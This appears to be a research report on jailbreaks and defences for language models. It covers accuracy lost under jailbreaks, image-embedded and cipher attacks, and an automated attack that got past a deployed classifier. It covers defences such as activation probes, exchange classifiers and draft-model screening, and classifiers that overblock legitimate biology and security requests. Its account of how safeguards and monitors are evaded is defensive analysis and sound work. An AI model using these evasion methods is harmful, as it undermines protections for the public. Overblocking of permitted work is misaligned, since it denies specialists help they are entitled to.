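Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out biology research tasks as an agent, searching the web and delegating work. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. The agent left part of its work in plain text, so the test doesn't show how much a fully hidden attack would lower scores. A more skilled attacker might also lose less performance.

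### Why defenders shouldn't count on the tax

Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the argument that a jailbreak does limited harm because the jailbroken model is less capable. Their advice is for developers writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, shrinks as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which leave the whole question recoverable. Some of the earlier attacks had another model rewrite the prompt, which can lose details that even a very capable model couldn't restore. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have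 done so.

The other reason is that an attacker doesn't have to use an average jailbreak. One of the 28 was an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models the classifier protected. Its most evasive versions reduced accuracy no more than its least evasive ones. One complicated cipher evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

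Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers, so the average tax includes many attacks that would fail in practice. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. The advice still holds, because a single effective, low-tax jailbreak is enough to undermine a safety case that relies on the tax.

### What a picture adds to the cost

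The tax study used only text, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses under an image attack. The closest evidence is *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on the same ordinary questions as text and as images. With images, GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on general knowledge and 1.1 on GPQA Diamond, and gained 0.7 on school maths. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.56% to 30.71% on school maths.

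Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.77% when it first copied out the text and then answered it as a separate typed question, so poor reading wasn't the main problem. When the question was in a picture, models tended to write much shorter answers and skip the working. Sun and colleagues largely removed the gap between picture and typed questions in two open models by training them on their own reasoning from typed questions, so this drawback for attackers could disappear quickly.

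*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with images and found that scores fell 13.5 points with one image and about 20 with more. Reasoning models lost less. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse on reasoning problems shown as pictures. Images may also impair recall, because *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that several strong models lost more on both knowledge and reasoning tasks than on perception tasks when text was shown as a picture.

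None of these tests involved a jailbreak or a harmful request. An attack that leaves the request in typed words and adds a suitable picture may reduce the model's ability much less than one that puts the request in the picture. In the tax study, role-play and other attacks without ciphers generally reduced performance by less than 10% on every model above Haiku 4.5. The framings that worked best in MMJailBench also leave the words readable, so an attacker using them may get past the safeguards and keep most of the model's ability.

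### Being seen and being recognised

Readable attacks carry a different risk for the attacker, because a provider can store and search them and have a person read them later, even if the classifier passed them at the time. Anthropic's July 2026 post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 lists offline monitoring, done after the conversation, as a layer in addition to classifiers. By then the provider can't take back an answer, but it can identify the account and the method.

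Hiding a long task is harder still. In the agent test, the model at first decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could have read. Even after the team pushed it to stay in cipher, it used the cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

A template that works for many requests is valuable to an attacker, but each use gives the defender another example of the pattern to learn from. Anthropic updated Fable 5's safeguards after a reported jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its attacks secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them. That precaution would make little sense if models couldn't learn to resist fixed patterns. But an attacker can still rebuild the underlying strategy in a new form.

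Rebuilding takes time and money, and how much depends on the target. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between flagship models. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. The UK AI Security Institute developed the automated attack from the tax study the following month.

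Attackers who seek specialised knowledge also target the subjects that developers watch most closely. Anthropic's July post lists cyber activities that its classifiers should always block, such as writing ransomware, and excludes fraud without malware from their scope. A short list lets a developer collect examples and tune a classifier for each item. This focus also has a drawback for defenders, since Anthropic still blocks many lower-risk security requests as a safety margin.

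According to the same post, the tax matters most to people without expertise. In Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, a jailbreak rates lower if only some of its outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which. An expert can discard the bad answers, but a novice, who has the most to gain from specialised help, may not notice them.

### Which costs shrink as models improve

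Better models understand more disguises and lose less accuracy under them, which helps the attacker. Longer reasoning also reduces the accuracy loss. Opus 4.6's average loss was 11.4% in its standard setting and 7.7% with maximum thinking. But reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to notice what a request is for. Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, whereas Shi and colleagues found that reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers in most of the older models they could compare.

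Visibility and repetition don't depend on the target model's ability. They may even become greater disadvantages for attackers over time, because providers can use better models to search their logs. Providers will probably keep watching specialised subjects closely as long as those subjects carry the most serious risks.

A more capable model helps an attacker more if the safeguard doesn't improve with it. In the invented example, if a new model understood 90% of heavily disguised requests and the safeguard stayed the same, the heavy disguise would succeed 54% of the time instead of 12%. It would then replace the moderate disguise as the attacker's best choice. Upgrading only the model can therefore make a service easier to jailbreak, even if the new model's safety training is no worse.

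## Which defences follow from these features?

When a safeguard lags behind its model, the obvious remedy is to use one that understands requests about as well as the model does. Several recent designs try to do this with little extra compute.

Each feature suggests a somewhat different defence. If a disguise changes a request's form but keeps its meaning, the safeguard should judge that meaning from both the request and the answer. If an attack works on many models, a defender can try it on a small one first. If people can read the content of a picture, a guard model can learn to read it too. With specialised requests, much of the difficulty is in not refusing legitimate specialists.

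### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic used to screen requests with one classifier and answers with another. Attackers got past both by spreading out harmful content or disguising it, so that neither classifier had enough to recognise it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how the company replaced the two classifiers.

The team first tried a single exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model answers, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes it. An answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful when read with the request that explains its wording.

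The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because a model the size of Claude Haiku had to process every answer. To save compute, the team put a classifier about a third of that size in front. The small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, and only the larger one can block an exchange. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so the team could make that stage very sensitive.

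The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer:

P(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)

Here a is the list of the model's internal activations at the current piece of text, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text, so one odd word can't trigger it. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per piece of text, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

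When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Guards built from related models may miss the same attacks, so a probe seems more useful as a second check than another guard of the same kind.

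Anthropic tested each version by paying people up to $35,000 to break it. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts as useful if it is at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Compute, % of old system | Live traffic refused, % |
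|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate rests on a single vulnerability. If its true rate were the same as the exchange classifier's, attackers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The data therefore don't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. The evidence is better for the three new designs as a group, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old pair's rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the team changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds,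 but the evidence for the saving in compute is much clearer.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but that result covers only one group of attackers working for a limited time. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The automated attack from the jailbreak tax study also got past Anthropic's deployed classifier.

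The paper reports no tests with images, audio or video, so its figures can't be applied directly to multimodal jailbreaks. An exchange classifier should still help, because the model usually answers in words even when a picture hides the request. But if the classifier receives only text, it has to judge the answer without part of the context, which is the weakness the exchange design was supposed to remove.

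A probe doesn't have this problem, since it reads activations the model computed after processing the picture. It's an open question whether a probe trained on text would recognise the same request in a picture. Some models share a refusal signal across kinds of input, which is encouraging, but harmful video may activate it only weakly.

### Do probes improve as models grow?

A probe might stay effective as the protected model grows, because it uses that model's representation of the request and doesn't have to decode the request separately. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probe accuracy changes with model size and the number of labelled examples.

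They trained probes on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million examples. One of their six text datasets covers disguised requests. Each pair of examples puts a harmful request and a nearly identical harmless one inside the same jailbreak wrapper, taken from a set of 261 known ones. Because both examples have the same wrapper, a probe has to tell them apart by the meaning of the request inside.

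Wu and Wei measured error as 1 minus AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random harmless example a higher score than a random harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5. With enough examples, the error falls to a floor that depends on the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

floor(N) = A × N^(−α)

With a limited number of examples D, the error is

error(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

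The constants A, α and B differ between tasks and model families. The team's most detailed example is a probe that detects false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, with A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 0.08 for one with 72 billion. The larger model also needs fewer examples to get close to its lowest error.

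The size law held for all six tasks, including the one with jailbreak wrappers, though only the Qwen2.5 family was tested this way on every task. When fitted on smaller models, the laws predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A developer could use them to estimate how many labelled examples a new model's probe will need before release. Each new model will need its own probe, because separately trained models use unrelated coordinates.

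A larger model helps the defender, but the improvement is slow. At α = 0.22, halving the error floor takes a model about 23 times as large. It is unclear whether this improvement is fast enough to offset the larger model's better understanding of disguises, which the study didn't measure.

AUROC can also overstate how well a safeguard would work. A live service needs a probe that catches attacks while flagging perhaps one harmless request in a thousand, and a probe with a high AUROC may do badly at that setting. The study used models without safety training and jailbreak wrappers that were already public. It included no images and no attacks designed to fool the probes.

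### Using transfer as a warning

Attackers usually want a jailbreak that works on many models, and defenders can exploit this. If a prompt written for a large model also works on a tiny one, the defender can run it on the tiny one first and check the result. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard based on this idea.

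A small draft model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 answers to each incoming prompt. A guard classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads the prompt with each answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If at least four of the 20 results (more than 15%) are unsafe labels or refusals by the draft model, the system refuses and never sends the prompt to the large model. The user never sees the drafts, so their poor quality doesn't matter.

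An attack doesn't have to succeed on the draft model every time to be detected. In Cai and colleagues' tests, harmless prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, whereas many attacks led to at least a few. If each of 20 independent drafts has probability p of being unsafe, the chance that at least four are unsafe is about 13% for p = 0.1, 59% for p = 0.2 and over 99% for p = 0.5. The real drafts come from one search procedure and aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how sharply detection depends on how well the attack transfers to the draft model.

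Compared with the same guard reading the prompt alone, the safeguard reduced missed attacks by 32.4% on average. The average hides a large difference between two kinds of attack:

- **Optimised suffixes.** The reduction was 57%. Some of these attacks transferred to the smallest models 88% of the time.
- **Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm.** The reduction was 7.74%. These are closer to ordinary language, and most of their transfer rates were below 20%.

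The prompt-only guard missed 28.4% of the evolved prompts written for Llama 3 70B. If the average improvement held in that case, between a fifth and about a quarter would still go undetected, depending on whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative to the original figure.

The safeguard wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as the guard alone. But those prompts came from a general benchmark of writing and problem-solving tasks, and the false-alarm rate for a virologist or a security engineer could be much higher. The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while a guard that waited for the large model's complete answer sometimes took more than five minutes.

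The team argues that an attacker would struggle to write a prompt that fools the large model but not the draft model, partly because the two split text into different pieces. This may be true of optimised strings, but it is less convincing for requests disguised so that only a capable model can decode them. A draft model with 125 million parameters will not understand such a request and will produce harmless nonsense, so the prompt will look safe.

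The safeguard therefore seems most effective against attacks that exploit widely shared weaknesses and least effective against those that exploit a strong model's understanding. It still hinders attackers, who would have to give up some transfer across models to avoid the draft model.

Cai and colleagues tested only text. Extending their defence to images would need a draft model that reads pictures about as well as the target does, because an attack in a picture fails on a model that can't read it. The defence would probably do little against gradient-optimised images, because the draft model can't detect an attack that doesn't transfer to it.

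### Safeguards that read the picture

The simplest defence against text rendered in an image is to extract the words with a text-recognition program and pass them to a text guard. This returns the request to the form the guard handles best.

However, extraction can't do better than the text guard that checks its output, and some text guards missed most of the attacks in the *STACK* comparison. The extraction program also has to read everything the model reads, and text that one system reads easily can be illegible to another.

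More fundamentally, extraction throws the picture away. When a harmless-looking question gets its meaning from a photo, there are no words to extract.

A simpler defence is a density screen, which blocks pictures with an unusual amount of fine detail. But Chen and colleagues could attribute an effect only to how closely the picture related to the request, so the screen measures the wrong property. It would pass a plain picture of text and might block an ordinary photo of a forest.

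Perplexity filters, which block prompts that a language model finds improbable, work on a similar principle for text. In Cai and colleagues' tests, such a filter sometimes caught more attacks than the other guards, but it also blocked 12% of the harmless prompts, six times as many as the others did. A prompt can be improbable because it contains an optimised suffix or because the writing is unusual, and an attacker can avoid the filter by writing fluent prompts.

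Guard models that read the picture and the text together address the problem directly if they are trained on disguised and divided requests. Ant Group trained SingGuard on such requests, and the smallest version caught far more of them than most other companies' guards did. Training data seems to matter more than size, at least among small guards.

Some companies already use this kind of check in image generators. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies to check all the text and images a user supplies, and then the finished picture. OpenAI's later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists combined analysis of the input images and the prompt among the product's protections. Chat models need the same ability but must cover a much wider range of possible harms.

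Speed is less of an obstacle than it first appears. If a service used SingGuard's slow reasoning mode only for the 10% of cases that its fast mode found suspicious, the average time per case would be

0.43 + 0.10 × 7.28 ≈ 1.16 seconds

Anthropic used the same method for text. It works only if the fast check flags the right 10% of cases, and the check is most likely to miss those in which each part looks harmless.

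Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful combinations. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, safety training on images and text protected a model against rendered requests much better than training on text alone. For models that anyone can download, this training may be the only protection, since the person running the model can leave out a guard. But developers can't collect examples of every way to divide a request between a picture and a sentence, so the model has to generalise from the examples it gets.

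### What a system card says about images

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse in the hate category, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The result is a good sign, but it doesn't measure resistance to image jailbreaks. OpenAI lists these requests separately from its jailbreak tests, in which attackers look for ways around a refusal. A model can become safer on forbidden requests with images and still be vulnerable to an attacker who spends a few hours choosing the right image.

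A comparison between developers would be more useful, but each developer's card uses its own tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which covers several companies' models, describes existing safety evaluations as fragmented. The controlled image studies are still a better basis for comparison than the cards because they tested models from several companies with the same prompts, although those models are older.

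For the same reason, a developer's claim that a new model is more robust than its predecessor is little evidence of how the new model's robustness compares with a competitor's.

### Letting specialists through

Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly in June 2026, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

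An average like this can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests. If biologists send 1% of those requests and all the errors fall on them, the service blocks 5% of their harmless requests. Anthropic's probe has a similar tendency, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

When attacks are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the other requests will block about 590 in total, and about 500 of those (85%) will be harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would block about 20,000 harmless requests alongside the 90 attacks. A provider can reduce the harm to users by making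 fewer mistaken blocks or by making each one less disruptive.

Anthropic's current approach combines both. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, another model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A doctor with an innocent question still gets an answer and an attacker gets a second chance, but both are dealing with a less capable model.

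Verified access is the other part of the approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Checking the organisation can establish, at least to some extent, who is asking, which is the hardest question for a classifier to answer.

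Verification takes longer than sending a chat message and suits laboratories and companies better than students or independent researchers, who will remain limited to the stricter model. This restricts them substantially because, according to Help Net Security, Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks.

OpenAI adjusts the boundary in the opposite direction, training GPT-6 Astra to be more conservative, and to refuse a wider range of requests with both good and bad uses, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Other users get the more permissive behaviour by default. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones, so the two goals don't always conflict. This depends on accurate flagging, though, and an attacker with a new account may have no history to flag.

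False refusals seem to be falling. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of the earlier ones were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

A count of blocks can't confirm this by itself. The count falls when a classifier makes fewer mistakes, but also when it misses more attacks or the developer decides to allow more. Part of an earlier change came from the developer allowing more, since Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. To tell these causes apart, a tester would have to run the same harmless specialist requests and the same attacks on both versions.

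### Attackers who adapt, and patches after release

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles existing methods. The best probe in Anthropic's study let through only about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed set, but the people who wrote those attacks weren't responding to the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can fit their defence too closely to those tests, and recommends regular testing by human attackers.

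OpenAI tests Astra with automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. It measures the result for a budget of n attempts:

defence rate(n) = share of cases in which none of the n attempts gets unsafe help

The rate can only fall as n rises, because the attacker needs just one success. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from those used in its training. This is better evidence than results on a fixed set, although the company's attackers may still lack ideas that outsiders would have.

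Testing should also cover the whole service. Anthropic's team found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak, because a classifier can't block requests that never reach it. Multimodal services have more places for this to happen, since text, images, audio and video may take separate routes to the model, and each route must be connected to the safeguards.

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the speed and breadth of the response matter. Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service around 1 July 2026, about three weeks after its launch, with a new classifier aimed at the reported jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

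A patch like this is strong evidence about one technique but weaker evidence about the next version of the same idea. OpenAI checks new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing, which stops old attacks from returning but has the same limitation.

More ambitiously, a developer can use each reported attack to generate many variations that change the wording, the pictures and how the request is divided between them, then train on some and test on the rest. If the defence also holds on the held-out variations, the developer may have blocked something closer to the attack's strategy and not just a template. The held-out variations would need to include pictures and recordings even when the original attack was typed, because what a model learns from text carries over only partly to other kinds of input.
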